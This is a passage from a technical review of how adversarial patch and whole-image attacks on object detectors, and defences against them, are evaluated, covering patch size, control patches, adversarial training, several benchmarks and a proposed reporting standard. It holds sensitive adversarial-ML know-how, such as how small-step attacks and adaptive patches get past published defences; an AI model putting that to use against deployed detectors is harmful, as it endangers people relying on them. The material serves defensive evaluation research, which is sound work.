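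Later work generally finds that larger patches are stronger. Liang and colleagues varied the patch's side length from a quarter of the shorter side of the person's box to the full length of that side, and cASR rose at most steps. Since cASR compares each patch with a grey one, this suggests that enlarging a patch makes its pattern more effective as well as hiding more of the person. In *AdvScene*, larger patches had higher success rates but still failed at steep angles and unfavourable distances. The printed patches that Long and colleagues tested on vehicles needed to be at least 80 to 90 centimetres wide.

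Patch size can also determine whether a defence seems to work. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested the FNC defence on Faster R-CNN. At the usual patch size, the defended detector kept an AP above 53 against every patch. At 1.5 times that size, it did no better than an undefended detector against the strongest patch.

Control patches matter more as patch size increases. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) measured a detector's confidence in real objects behind patches of different sizes. For a person, confidence was 0.68 with a patch 4 centimetres square, 0.17 at 7 centimetres and zero at 11. For a tennis racket, it was still 0.86 at 7 centimetres but fell to 0.09 at 11. The researchers accepted a result only if a patch of random noise left confidence at least 0.3 higher than the adversarial patch did. They report no result for a plant or a bottle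 at 16 centimetres because the patch covered too much of the object.

This is a sensible safeguard, but it can't apply to attacks that fail. A confidence of 0.86 behind the adversarial patch would require 1.16 behind the control, which is above the maximum of 1. If a study excluded all such cases, only the successful attacks would remain. Measuring the control at every size and plotting both curves avoids this problem and shows the size at which a plain patch would do as well.

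### Detecting the patch instead

A large, bright patch may hide a car from one detector but still attract attention. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, trained a detector on drone images from VisDrone to find cars, vans, trucks and buses. He then optimised 24 patches, many partly transparent, against that detector and trained a second one to find the patches.

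The vehicle detector had a mean F1 score of 0.55 on vehicles without patches and 0.38 on vehicles with them. The patch detector's mean was 0.68. Van Etten states that the patches were on average 24% more detectable than the objects they were meant to hide. The 24% is the relative increase from 0.55, the score for vehicles without patches, to 0.68.

The patch detector had an advantage because it had trained on 10 of the 24 patches. On the other 14, its mean score was about 0.64, still 17% above the score for vehicles. The patches look easier to find partly because the vehicle detector is weak. If its F1 had been 0.75, for example, the same patches would have looked harder to find than the vehicles.

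Van Etten found that larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to detect. Two black-and-white patches were exceptions. One reduced the vehicle score to 0.25, the lowest for any patch, but the patch detector scored only 0.13 on it. He suggests that these two differed too much from the training patches, which were mostly coloured. That can't be the full explanation, because two of the training patches were also labelled grey, and the detector scored 0.89 on two other grey patches it had never seen.

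His results include no unoptimised control patch, so they don't show how much of the fall from 0.55 to 0.38 a plain patch would have caused. Controls would also be useful for testing the patch detector. If it also reported plain grey squares, road markings or roof hatches, an operator would have many false alarms to check.

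## Baselines in claims about defences

A paper that proposes a defence usually shows that a defended detector keeps more of its accuracy under attack than an undefended one. How large that gain looks depends on how good the undefended detector is, how strong the attack is and which other defences the paper compares it with. A weak detector, attack or rival defence makes the new defence look better than it is.

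### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training. The developer repeatedly attacks the current version of the detector during training and adjusts its weights to reduce its errors on the attacked images. With $\theta$ for the weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its true boxes and $\delta$ for the perturbation, the aim is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y) \right]$$

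Adversarial training attacks each image to maximise the detector's loss, then updates the weights to minimise that loss. The attack must be recomputed after each update because the weights have changed, so training against a ten-step attack takes roughly ten times as long as ordinary training. The resulting detector is usually less accurate on clean images.

### A change of step size

Li, Chen and Hu (2023) retested three specialised versions of this defence in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*. For each object, MTD attacks either the class or the box position, whichever has the larger error. CWAT weights the objects so that common classes don't dominate the attack. RobustDet adds a small network that predicts whether an image contains an attack and adapts the detector's weights accordingly.

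The original tests of all three used only SSD, a detector from 2016, with low-resolution images. The attacks were also mild, namely FGSM and a version of PGD with steps as large as the whole perturbation budget.

PGD moves every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that increases the error, then trims any change that exceeds the budget. With a budget of 8 out of 255 and a step of 8, an attack that starts from the clean image pushes every value to its limit on the first step. After that, the total change to each value can only be −8, 0 or +8. Steps of 2 allow nine possible changes and let the attack correct itself as it proceeds. Li and colleagues tried four step sizes, found that a quarter of the budget was the most effective, and ran 20 steps. The table gives AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on VOC, for SSD with 300×300-pixel images.

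| Training method | Clean | Attack on class labels | Attack on box positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| RobustDet | 75.4 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| MTD | 55.3 | 19.6 | 38.1 |
| CWAT | 54.2 | 21.0 | 38.5 |
| Plain adversarial training | 54.8 | 20.7 | 37.7 |

RobustDet's developers reported a score of 41.5 under the attack on class labels. Li and colleagues used the released code and weights with the same budget, changed only the step size, and found that RobustDet scored 0.7. The undefended detector scored 1.3. The difference means little this close to zero, but RobustDet clearly gave no protection. Li and colleagues found that its extra network recognised only large perturbations, so an attack using several small updates got past it.

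The three methods that held up lowered clean accuracy by about 21 points, while RobustDet lowered it by less than one. This difference could have been a warning, because a defence that seems to lose almost no clean accuracy should be tested with a particularly strong attack.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, from August 2026, still repeats the original claim that RobustDet scores higher than MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images. In the retest, that claim held only for clean images.

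The results for MTD and CWAT show a different problem, which is that a defence's gain over an undefended detector can come almost entirely from plain adversarial training. Under the attack on class labels, CWAT gains 19.7 points over the undefended detector, but plain adversarial training gains 19.4, so the class weighting added almost nothing. MTD did slightly worse than plain adversarial training.

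### The backbone and the training recipe

All these detectors had backbones pretrained on ordinary images. Li and colleagues instead started from a backbone that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also changed the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight updates, and cut the backbone's learning rate to a tenth of the usual rate. The results are for Faster R-CNN with plain adversarial training and larger images, under the attack on class labels.

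| Starting backbone | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | SGD | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
| Robust | SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Robust | AdamW | Full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

The full recipe raised the clean score by 11.2 points and the attacked score by 13.2. Changing only the backbone accounts for 10 of those 13 points. But a robust backbone isn't enough. In the fourth row, training with AdamW at the full learning rate lost nearly all of the benefit, probably because it overwrote what the backbone had learned.

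With the new recipe, MTD scored 30.8 under attack on Faster R-CNN, and CWAT and the plain version both scored 32.2. The recipe therefore mattered far more than the choice among the three methods. But on SSD, CWAT still led the plain version by 2.5 points.

The robust backbone had extra training on a much larger image collection, and adversarial pretraining takes about three or four times as long as ordinary pretraining. Li and colleagues trained a detector with an ordinary backbone for ten times as long, and its robustness improved only slightly, so extra computing time doesn't explain the gain, but the extra data may. Either way, a study that gives its own method a robust backbone and competing methods an ordinary one would credit its method with the backbone's effect.

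Pretraining also complicates the evaluation of newer defences. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) modifies SSD so that a small change in the image can cause only a limited change in most of the network's outputs. With adversarial training added, the modified detector scored up to 15 points higher on unfamiliar attacks than an adversarially trained SSD with the same training set-up. This comparison tests the modification fairly, but an ordinary SSD can start from pretrained weights, unlike the modified network. Someone choosing between them would want a comparison with an SSD that started from a robust backbone.

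### Equal budgets, unequal attacks

RobustDet's two scores came from attacks with the same budget, so a budget limits what an attack may do but doesn't measure how effective the attack is within that limit. The same budget can also mean different things for different attacks, as it does for CAA and EBAD, two of the attacks that Winter and colleagues compared. In CAA, ε limits only each step, so ten steps with ε = 10 could in principle change a pixel value by 100, compared with 10 for EBAD. A defence that withstood EBAD but failed against CAA at the same ε might have failed only because the perturbation was larger.

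Budgets based on different norms are even harder to compare. Li and colleagues cap the change to each pixel value. Lébé and colleagues instead cap the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attack spreads a Euclidean budget $\epsilon$ evenly over an image $w$ pixels wide and $h$ pixels high, with three colour values per pixel, each value changes by

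$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{3wh}}$$

A Euclidean budget of ε = 2, which Lébé and colleagues use in an example, changes each value by about 1 step out of 255 when spread evenly over an image 300 pixels square, and by about 0.4 steps over an image of 1,000 by 600 pixels. If the attacker concentrates the budget on 1% of the values in the smaller image, each of those values changes by about 10 steps. A Euclidean budget of 2 is therefore neither simply larger nor simply smaller than a cap of 8 per value, and its effect depends on the image size.

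Winter and colleagues found that the Euclidean norm tracked visible distortion better than the largest pixel change did. Visibility also varied a good deal between images under the same attack. For CAA at ε = 30, the perceptual measure LPIPS averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13.

### Training without attacks as a baseline

Adversarial training usually gives a detector more training on images like those in the test, which can improve its results even if none of the images contain attacks. Winter and colleagues trained one copy of YOLOv3 further on clean VOC images and other copies on attacked versions of the same images, so the first copy serves as a control for this effect.

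| Further training on | Clean | EBAD, ε = 10 | CAA, ε = 10 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 22.0 | 12.3 | 6.6 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 48.7 | 28.0 | 8.3 |
| EBAD images, ε = 10 | 75.4 | 70.1 | 67.0 | 36.9 |
| OSFD images | 73.5 | 73.6 | 73.9 | 69.1 |

Training on EBAD images raised the score under EBAD by 48 points, but the control, training on clean images, raised it by 27. Without the control, a reader would credit the attacked images with all 48 points, more than twice their real contribution. Against OSFD, training on clean images hardly helped, so almost all of the gain there comes from the attacked images.

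In the last row, the detector trained on OSFD images also scored slightly higher under EBAD and CAA than on clean images. An attack optimised on that detector should lower its score, so this is another sign that the researchers reused images made for the original weights. If so, the table measures resistance to old attacks. This YOLOv3 kept 69.1 points under OSFD, while Li and colleagues' best Faster R-CNN kept only 32.2, but the two scores don't show which training method is better. Li and colleagues attacked each defended detector afresh, which may explain much of the gap.

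### Eleven patch defences

Patch defences often try to find and remove the patch before the image reaches the detector. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 patch defences with 13 attacks and 11 detectors. The team optimised 94 patches with white-box access to the detectors and pasted them into photographs of people, which gave 94,000 images. The table shows AP for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for six of the defences, under attacks designed without knowledge of the defence.

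| Defence | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 |

Without a defence, the mean was 30.7. The top three defences are almost tied on the mean but up to 15 points apart on their worst results, and an attacker who can choose the patch would pick the one that produces the worst result. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

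How much a defence appears to help depends heavily on how the detector performs without it. NutNet raised the mean AP of Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, from 4.6 to 66.6, but lowered that of YOLOv7 from 65.1 to 63.7. YOLOv7 had lost much less to the patches, so NutNet had less to recover and its own mistakes outweighed its help. A paper that tested only one of these detectors could make NutNet look excellent or useless.

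The same problem affects one of the study's own conclusions. Zheng and colleagues report that the defences perform poorly against patches designed to look natural, such as a picture of a dog, because most of the defences raise AP only slightly. But AP without a defence was already 71 to 73 under the two natural-looking attacks, compared with 34 to 44 under three other attacks. With PAD, AP rose to 83 to 85 for the natural-looking patches and 68 to 74 for the others. SAC did fail to find the natural-looking patches, and its masks barely overlapped them. But even after SAC was applied, people were easier to detect in those images than in images with the other patches.

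Rival defences can be weak baselines too. SAC uses a network that learns to recognise patches from examples, so its performance depends on its training examples. Zheng and colleagues retrained it on part of their dataset and tested it on a kind of patch that neither version had trained on. AP rose from 4.2 to 71.3. The released version of NAPGuard scored 52.2 on the same patches. NAPGuard is therefore far ahead of SAC when the released versions are compared, far behind when only SAC is retrained, and about two points ahead when both are retrained.

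### Finding the patch and finding the person

Some studies judge a patch defence by how accurately it locates the patch. Zheng and colleagues found that this can give the wrong ranking. NAPGuard's masks matched the patches best, but NutNet, whose masks were average, let the fewest attacks succeed. On one natural-looking attack, the detector's AP for people was 74.0 with NAPGuard and 84.6 with PAD, although NAPGuard's masks had an overlap score of 35.0 and PAD's only 18.6.

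A mask doesn't have to match the patch exactly to stop it from working. Its IoU with the patch is 0.5 if it covers half the patch and nothing else, which may be enough to break the pattern, or if it covers the whole patch and an equal area around it. Masking that extra area does no harm if it is a wall, but may hide the person if it includes their head and legs. In physical tests with printed patches, PAD performed worse than many of the other defences because it often misidentified people as patches.

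Zheng and colleagues recommend measuring the AP of the attacked object instead, since it agreed closely with the attack success rate after the defence. This is unsurprising, because both depend on whether the detector still finds the person. But users care about detection, and an accurate mask is only a step towards it.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on the defences, and several lost much of their benefit. SAC was easy to bypass. LGS smooths areas with abrupt changes between pixels, so a smooth patch can get around it. PAD remained largely unaffected. The researchers attribute this to its large segmentation model, which makes it hard to compute useful gradients for the attack.

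This is weaker evidence for PAD than it may seem. If gradients are hard to compute, the attack may have failed because it was weak, as the original attacks on RobustDet did. An attack that queries the detector and uses only its outputs needs no gradients, so it would be a useful check.

Tests of defences that use randomness also depend on what the attacker knows. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a driving defence that generates a varied group of detectors for each frame. It distinguishes an attacker who optimises on the undefended detector from one who knows the whole defence except the random numbers it will draw. The second attacker can still optimise a patch to work on average over many draws, so a test that optimised the patch for a single draw would be too easy for the defence to pass.

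Two of the 11 defences are certified, meaning they have a mathematical guarantee against patches within stated limits. With one patch on YOLOv3, they scored 68.5 and 69.2, compared with 87.4 for NutNet. But this test used an existing attack, and the main benefit of a guarantee is that it also holds against adaptive attacks nobody has tried yet.

### Confidence and AP in an aerial defence

During training, the defence in *ARMOR* blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts patches of random noise on the cars, then mixes the original images back in. The main tests use 63 images from one street camera, with a patch on each car's roof. The detector in the first row was trained on other aerial images but not on this street. Each cell gives average confidence, then AP. In each row, the defence-aware patch is optimised on that row's detector.

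| Training | Clean | Patch made for the first detector | Defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aerial images only | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.14 / 0.19 |
| Street images | 0.89 / 0.98 | 0.18 / 0.39 | 0.11 / 0.27 |
| Street images with simulated weather | 0.96 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.99 | 0.14 / 0.95 |
| Random patches and blacked-out backgrounds added | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.76 / 0.47 | 0.59 / 0.30 |
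| Full defence | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 0.97 |

Ordinary training on street images with simulated weather raises AP against defence-aware patches from 0.19 to 0.95, and the full defence adds only 0.02. Measured by confidence, the ordinary training has no effect, while the full defence raises the score from 0.14 to 0.62. A paper that reported only AP and compared the full defence with the first row would credit the defence with a gain that weather simulation could have provided.

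Both numbers in the third row can be right, because AP depends only on how the detections rank by score. The patched cars have very low scores, but false boxes have even lower ones. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector would report almost none of the cars. A much lower threshold might detect many of them without any new defence.

That simple alternative would need to be tested on clean and attacked images together, because false detections on clean images can score as low as a patched object. Wu, Guo and colleagues point this out for stop signs.

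The fourth row shows the opposite problem. Against defence-aware patches, this version's average confidence on true cars is almost as high as the full defence's (0.59 compared with 0.62). But its AP is only 0.30 because it also reports many false cars, which that average excludes.

The attacks on ARMOR and on the rival defences weren't equally strong. The researchers optimised the defence-aware patch for ARMOR on ARMOR, but for the rival filters they used a patch optimised on the detector behind the filter. The rivals therefore faced an easier test, and still reached a confidence of only 0.14 to 0.30. The main attack on ARMOR started from the patch made for the first detector. Starting from a random pattern was more effective, lowering ARMOR's confidence from 0.62 to 0.48 and its lead over the best rival from 0.32 to 0.18, although a fully adaptive attack might lower the rival's score too.

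### What a defence costs on clean images

A robust model's clean accuracy is hard to judge without knowing what an ordinary model would achieve. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the difference in clean accuracy between ordinary models and 186 robust image classifiers from a public leaderboard. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust models scored on average. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of tiny images with 10 and 100 classes.

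| Test | Mean clean accuracy, robust models | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind the median ordinary model | Behind the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixel cap of 8 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean budget of 0.5 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, pixel cap of 8 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, pixel cap of 4 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

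The last column is the best estimate of how much the defence itself lowers the score. The gap to the best ordinary model also includes differences in architecture and training data, but it is what a user gives up by choosing the robust model. Bunzel recommends that papers on robust models report such gaps as standard. About half of the architecture matches use a related architecture rather than the same one, chosen because someone had published an ordinary model's score for it. Using only exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points.

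No equivalent survey seems to exist for detectors, but the COCO results of Li and colleagues allow a small one. Their scores are averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, and the attack on class labels could change each pixel value by up to 4. All the detectors have a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Detector | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, robust recipe | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, robust recipe |
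|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 40.5 | 29.9 | 0.0 | 14.8 |
| FCOS | 41.9 | 30.5 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| DN-DETR | 41.4 | 31.8 | 0.1 | 16.8 |

Robust training lowered AP on clean images by about 10 or 11 points, around a quarter of the clean score, and raised AP under attack by about 15 to 17 points. If scores on clean and attacked images could be averaged, the robust Faster R-CNN would have the higher average score only when more than about 42% of images contained an attack. AP doesn't average exactly this way, and an attacker would choose the images that matter most, so the real break-even point could be much lower.

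The loss in clean accuracy also depends on how the detector is trained. In the VOC tests, Li and colleagues varied how many times the training reused each batch of images to strengthen the attack. Faster R-CNN scored 75.7 on clean images and 25.7 under attack with two passes, and 69.7 and 32.2 with four. With six passes, both scores were lower than with four. Comparing two defences at a single setting each can therefore reflect how their developers balanced clean accuracy against robustness as much as how good the methods are.

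Robust detectors trail the best ordinary detector in clean accuracy by much more than they trail an ordinary detector of the same design. Li and colleagues' most accurate robust detector, a version of FCOS with a newer backbone, scored 36.6 on clean COCO images. DETA, the most accurate of the transformer detectors that Yahn and colleagues tested, scored 62.9. DETA is a much stronger design, so robust training accounts for only part of the 26-point difference. DETA's score fell to 3.7 under Yahn and colleagues' attack that hides objects, while the robust FCOS's score fell to 21.0 under an attack on class labels.

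## Benchmarks and what a study should report

Different teams attacked the robust FCOS and DETA in different ways, so the published scores can't show which detector is harder to fool. A shared benchmark makes results easier to compare by fixing some of the choices for everyone who uses it. Four shared evaluations of detectors fix quite different things:

- PADetBench, by Lian and colleagues, puts existing adversarial patterns on objects in a driving simulator.
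- Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, put patches on road signs in real street photographs.
- Winter and colleagues compare whole-image attacks on standard test photographs.
- Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* is an undated set of results from an open-source test bed for attacks and defences.

| | PADetBench | REAP | Winter and colleagues | Armory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
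| Images | 7,200 simulated views per attack | 8,433 photographs with 14,651 signs | VOC2007 test photographs | 15 to 31 simulated images per result |
| Attacks | 23 existing physical patterns | Patches optimised on each detector | 4 whole-image attacks | 2 patch attacks |
| Detectors | 48 | 3, each with and without adversarial training | 7 | Colour only or colour plus depth, some with a defence |
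| Scores | Recall, mAP | Miss rate, success rate, mAP | mAP, merged-class AP, share of objects correctly named | mAP, misses, false boxes, wrong labels |
| Unoptimised control | Random noise | None | None | None |
| What still varies | How much of the object a pattern covers | How much of the sign a patch covers | How visible each attack is | Software version, number of images |

### The same views for every attack

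A fair comparison of printed patterns needs the same light, angle and distance for each, which is almost impossible to arrange outdoors. PADetBench avoids this by using CARLA, a driving simulator. For each attack, it renders three objects in ten kinds of weather at three places, from 80 camera positions. It also renders the same views with the objects clean and with random noise on them.

The noise results are probably the most useful part. They are mAP scores for vehicles at a threshold of 0.5. ACTIVE, a camouflage pattern, is one of the strongest attacks in the benchmark.

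| Detector | Clean | Random noise | ACTIVE | Relative drop, noise | Relative drop, ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77.2 | 37.5 | 14.1 | 51% | 82% |
| ATSS | 83.0 | 47.7 | 23.1 | 43% | 72% |
| DETR | 63.6 | 11.4 | 4.8 | 82% | 92% |
| YOLOv8 | 92.9 | 79.1 | 76.1 | 15% | 18% |

An unoptimised noise pattern lowered DETR's score by 82% from its clean value. On YOLOv8, noise lowered the score more than six of the eight adversarial patterns did, although some of those came from work on other tasks, such as misleading depth estimates. Lian and colleagues calculate success rates from the clean score, so the rate for ACTIVE includes the drop that any strange texture would have caused. Readers can correct for this because the noise scores are in the same tables. ACTIVE lowers Faster R-CNN's mAP by 62% relative to the noise score.

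The benchmark's main score is recall because it treats an attack's error rate as the share of objects the detector misses, or one minus recall. Recall suits attacks that hide objects, but it ignores false boxes. The paper also describes the 0.5 in its scores as a confidence threshold. In MMDetection, the library behind the benchmark, that number is normally an IoU threshold, so the description is probably a mistake, and a reader who took it literally would misunderstand every score.

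PADetBench identifies its detectors better, listing a configuration file for each of the 48. The list shows, for example, that its DINO has a ResNet-50 backbone and was trained for 12 epochs, whereas the DINO that Winter and colleagues tested has a Swin-L backbone. The detector labelled "Libra R-CNN", which the paper classes as two-stage, has a configuration file for a version of RetinaNet, a one-stage design, and readers can see this mismatch only because the file names are listed.

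The attacks were also weaker in PADetBench than in the papers that introduced them. Lian and colleagues found that the attacks became more effective without rain, snow, fog, darkness and long distances. Some of the original success rates therefore probably reflect easy viewing conditions.

### Patches on real road signs

Hingun and colleagues added simulated patches to images of real streets. For each sign, they worked out how to tilt and scale a flat patch to match the sign's position, and how to adjust its contrast and brightness to match the light. An attacker can optimise a patch through both steps. Removing the lighting step lowered the mAP of the detector YOLOF under attack from 47.4 to 30.6, so a test that pasted in patches at full brightness would have exaggerated the threat.

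They also ran the same attacks on a drawn sign pasted into photographs, a common method in earlier work. The table gives the range of success rates across three ordinary detectors on a version of the benchmark that groups signs into 11 classes by shape and size.

| Patch | Drawn signs | Real signs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 inches | 57–89% | 28–39% |
| 10 × 20 inches | 73–91% | 38–56% |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 96–100% | 82–86% |

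Hingun and colleagues conclude that existing patch attacks fail on most images. That is true of the smallest patch but not of the largest, which is about the size earlier studies used on stop signs. The paper's conclusion also gives an attack success rate below 28% against undefended detectors, but its table gives 28% to 39%.

These averages also depend on the mix of signs. On Faster R-CNN, the smallest patch succeeded on 80% of square signs, where it covers about 18% of the sign, and on 10% of the largest rectangular ones, where it covers about 6%. The average gives each class equal weight, but more than half of the signs are circles, on which the patch succeeded only 26% of the time. Weighting each class by its number of signs would lower the overall rate from 39% to about 32%.

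The missing control matters most for large patches. Two 10 × 20 inch patches together have 92% of the area of the smallest rectangular sign, so two sheets of plain paper that size might hide the sign just as well. In an extra test, a patch that covered the whole sign succeeded more than 99% of the time on every ordinary detector, but without a plain cover for comparison, we can learn almost nothing from that figure about the pattern's effect.

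### Whole-image attacks at a measured cost

Winter and colleagues left physical attacks out of their benchmark because lighting and printing are hard to reproduce. They also left out patches, because a patch is better judged by its size and realism than by how much it changes the pixels. They included only attacks with public code. The benchmark therefore has no recent whole-image attack that only hides objects, since none had public code.

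Every attack is tested on the same detectors and photographs, but the attacks vary in strength because each runs with the default settings from its own paper. The benchmark also measures how visible each attack's changes are. From their own inspection, Winter and colleagues judge changes with an LPIPS below 0.2 as hardly visible and changes above 0.3 as visible. A stricter comparison would tune every attack to the same LPIPS before comparing the damage. Without this, readers have to weigh damage against visibility themselves, though having both measurements is still much better than having only the damage.

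The paper also has an error in its table of localisation and classification scores. FCOS and Mask R-CNN have identical values in every column, although their clean mAPs are 78.9 and 86.9, so one row is almost certainly a copy of the other. If the predicted boxes were public, anyone could calculate the correct scores.

### Clean and attacked scores side by side

Armory's tables are the simplest of the four and in some ways the most informative. Each row gives the clean and attacked values of every score. On 20 simulated street images, an adversarial patch lowered mAP from 0.79 to 0.38. The share of objects found (recall) fell from 0.82 to 0.57, and false boxes rose from about 4 per image to 43. Reporting only recall would have left out the increase in false boxes.

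Drops can't replace the scores themselves, as one pair of rows shows. On overhead images, the Robust DPatch attack lowered an undefended detector's score from 0.65 to 0.43 and a defended one's from 0.59 to 0.40. The defended detector has the smaller drop in both absolute terms (19 points against 22) and relative terms (32% against 34%), but it scores worse both with and without the attack, so there is no reason to use it.

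All these differences come from very few images. If a patch hid 8 of 20 independent objects, the success rate would be 40%, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 61%. Each image contains more than one object, but objects in the same scene aren't independent. The tables list the attacks' learning rates and numbers of steps, but not the patch sizes or detection thresholds.

### A checklist written for classifiers

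Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, wrote a checklist for testing defences. Its main examples are image classifiers, but much of it applies to detectors unchanged:

- State the attacker's goals, knowledge and limits precisely enough that an experiment could prove the claim wrong.
- Attack the whole system, including the defence, with attacks adapted to it.
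- Report accuracy without an attack.
- Check that the attack behaves as it should. Many steps should beat one step, a larger budget should never do less damage, and white-box attacks should beat transfer attacks. Doubling the number of steps should change nothing.
- Give every attack setting, and release the code and the exact model.

The checklist includes trying different step sizes, which revealed that RobustDet's apparent robustness came from a weak attack. Carlini and colleagues also consider running existing attacks with default settings insufficient for testing a defence. PADetBench uses ready-made patterns and Winter's benchmark uses default settings, so a good score on either shows little beyond resistance to known attacks.

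Carlini and colleagues warn that the items in their checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient" and that following it blindly could do harm. A revised version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), a paper on adversarial training, shows one way this can happen. Its appendix goes through the checklist item by item, but the entry for clean accuracy is just "We reported", and the entry for attack settings only points to a figure. A reporting standard that requires values is harder to satisfy with entries like these.

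One recommendation needs some adapting. Carlini and colleagues advise counting success per example, so that a model fails on an image if any of the attacks succeeds there. AP can't work this way, because it ranks boxes from all images together. For objects that a detector found before the attack, an evaluator can instead calculate

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{a}\, h_{a,i}$$

where $N$ is the number of those objects and $h_{a,i}$ is 1 if attack $a$ hides object $i$ and 0 otherwise. If two attacks each hide 50 of 100 cars, this rate could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, depending on how many cars both attacks hide. The average of the two attacks would be 50% in every case.

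Other checks are uninformative for patches. For example, Carlini and colleagues suggest raising the budget until the attack reaches 100% success, to confirm that it works. But a patch that covers the object will nearly always succeed, whatever its pattern. Their checklist includes random noise as a special-case test, but every patch evaluation should include a control. The checklist has no items on IoU thresholds, resizing, tiling or duplicate boxes, because those issues mostly don't arise for classifiers.

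### A reporting standard for detectors

The table lists what a study should report so that others can interpret and compare its results. The last column lists benchmarks or guidelines that already include each item. "Inferred" means that none of these benchmarks or guidelines includes the item, and that it is based on the measurements in the earlier sections.

| Report | Error it prevents | Basis |
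|---|---|---|
| Target weights, configuration file and software version | Treating two detectors with the same name as one | PADetBench, Armory, Carlini and colleagues |
| Clean AP on the exact test images | Blaming the attack for difficult images or bad weather | All four benchmarks, Carlini and colleagues |
| The target's score on a standard test set, beside a published score for the same design | Mistaking a badly trained detector for a vulnerable design | Inferred |
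| Native and input resolution, resizing method, and whether the attack comes before or after resizing | Confusing a blurred attack with a robust detector | Input size in REAP, the rest inferred |
| Tile size, overlap and merging rule | Confusing the effect of tiling with that of larger objects | Inferred |
| Thresholds for IoU, confidence and duplicate removal | Making an attack look stronger by moving a threshold | IoU in Winter and colleagues, confidence in REAP, duplicates inferred |
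| Score with an unoptimised control | Crediting the pattern with harm that any covering would do | PADetBench |
| Source model, budget, step size and number of steps | Mistaking a weak attack for a strong detector | Carlini and colleagues |
| Patch area as a share of the object, and patch width in pixels at the network's input | Comparing patterns that differ mainly in size | Inferred |
| Scores before and after the attack, as well as drops | Hiding a low clean score behind a percentage | Armory, REAP |
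| Missed objects and false boxes, counted separately | Confusing hidden cars with invented ones | Armory |
| Repeated runs and intervals | Reading noise as a difference | Inferred |
| Code, weights, full-resolution attack files and all predicted boxes | Testing a poor copy and calling it a failed replication | Code and weights in Carlini and colleagues, the rest inferred |

Resolution is easiest to report as a sequence of steps, such as "patch pasted into the 3,840-pixel frame, frame shrunk to 640 pixels by averaging, detector run". The two sizes alone don't show whether the patch shrank with the car. The order can matter a lot, since the AFOG attack lost most of its effect after a single resizing.

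A good rule, which Hingun and colleagues follow, is to choose the confidence threshold with the best F1 score on clean images and keep it for the attacked ones. When they compare drawn signs with real signs, they adjust the threshold so that the detector misses the same share of clean signs in both sets.

A grey control patch is usually a harder test than a noise patch, so it is the better choice if a study can run only one. For whole-image attacks, the equivalent control is random noise with the same perturbation budget as the attack. Controls are already fairly common in individual studies. For example, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests grey, noise and white patches alongside its own.

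The same study shows why reports should name the source model. Two of its three rival patches came from YOLOv5s and the other from YOLOv4s, so differences between the rivals may partly reflect their source models. Comparisons with published numbers are even weaker. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* puts its own success rate in a table with results that other teams obtained under their own protocols. The difference in protocols is clearly disclosed, but readers still can't use the table to rank the attacks.

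It is better to report results at several patch sizes than at one, because two studies that each report one size may have no size in common. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* uses patches half as wide as the shorter side of a person's bounding box, and its appendix repeats the tests at a quarter and three-quarters of that side. *AdvScene* sets the patch size to 20% of the target object by default.

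None of the four benchmarks reports confidence intervals for its scores under attack. AP has no simple formula for these intervals, but resampling can estimate them. If the test images come from 40 flights, the evaluator draws 40 flights at random, allowing repeats, recalculates AP, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. Drawing individual frames instead of whole flights would make the interval too narrow. For a success rate near 50%, a 95% interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points requires about 385 independent objects.

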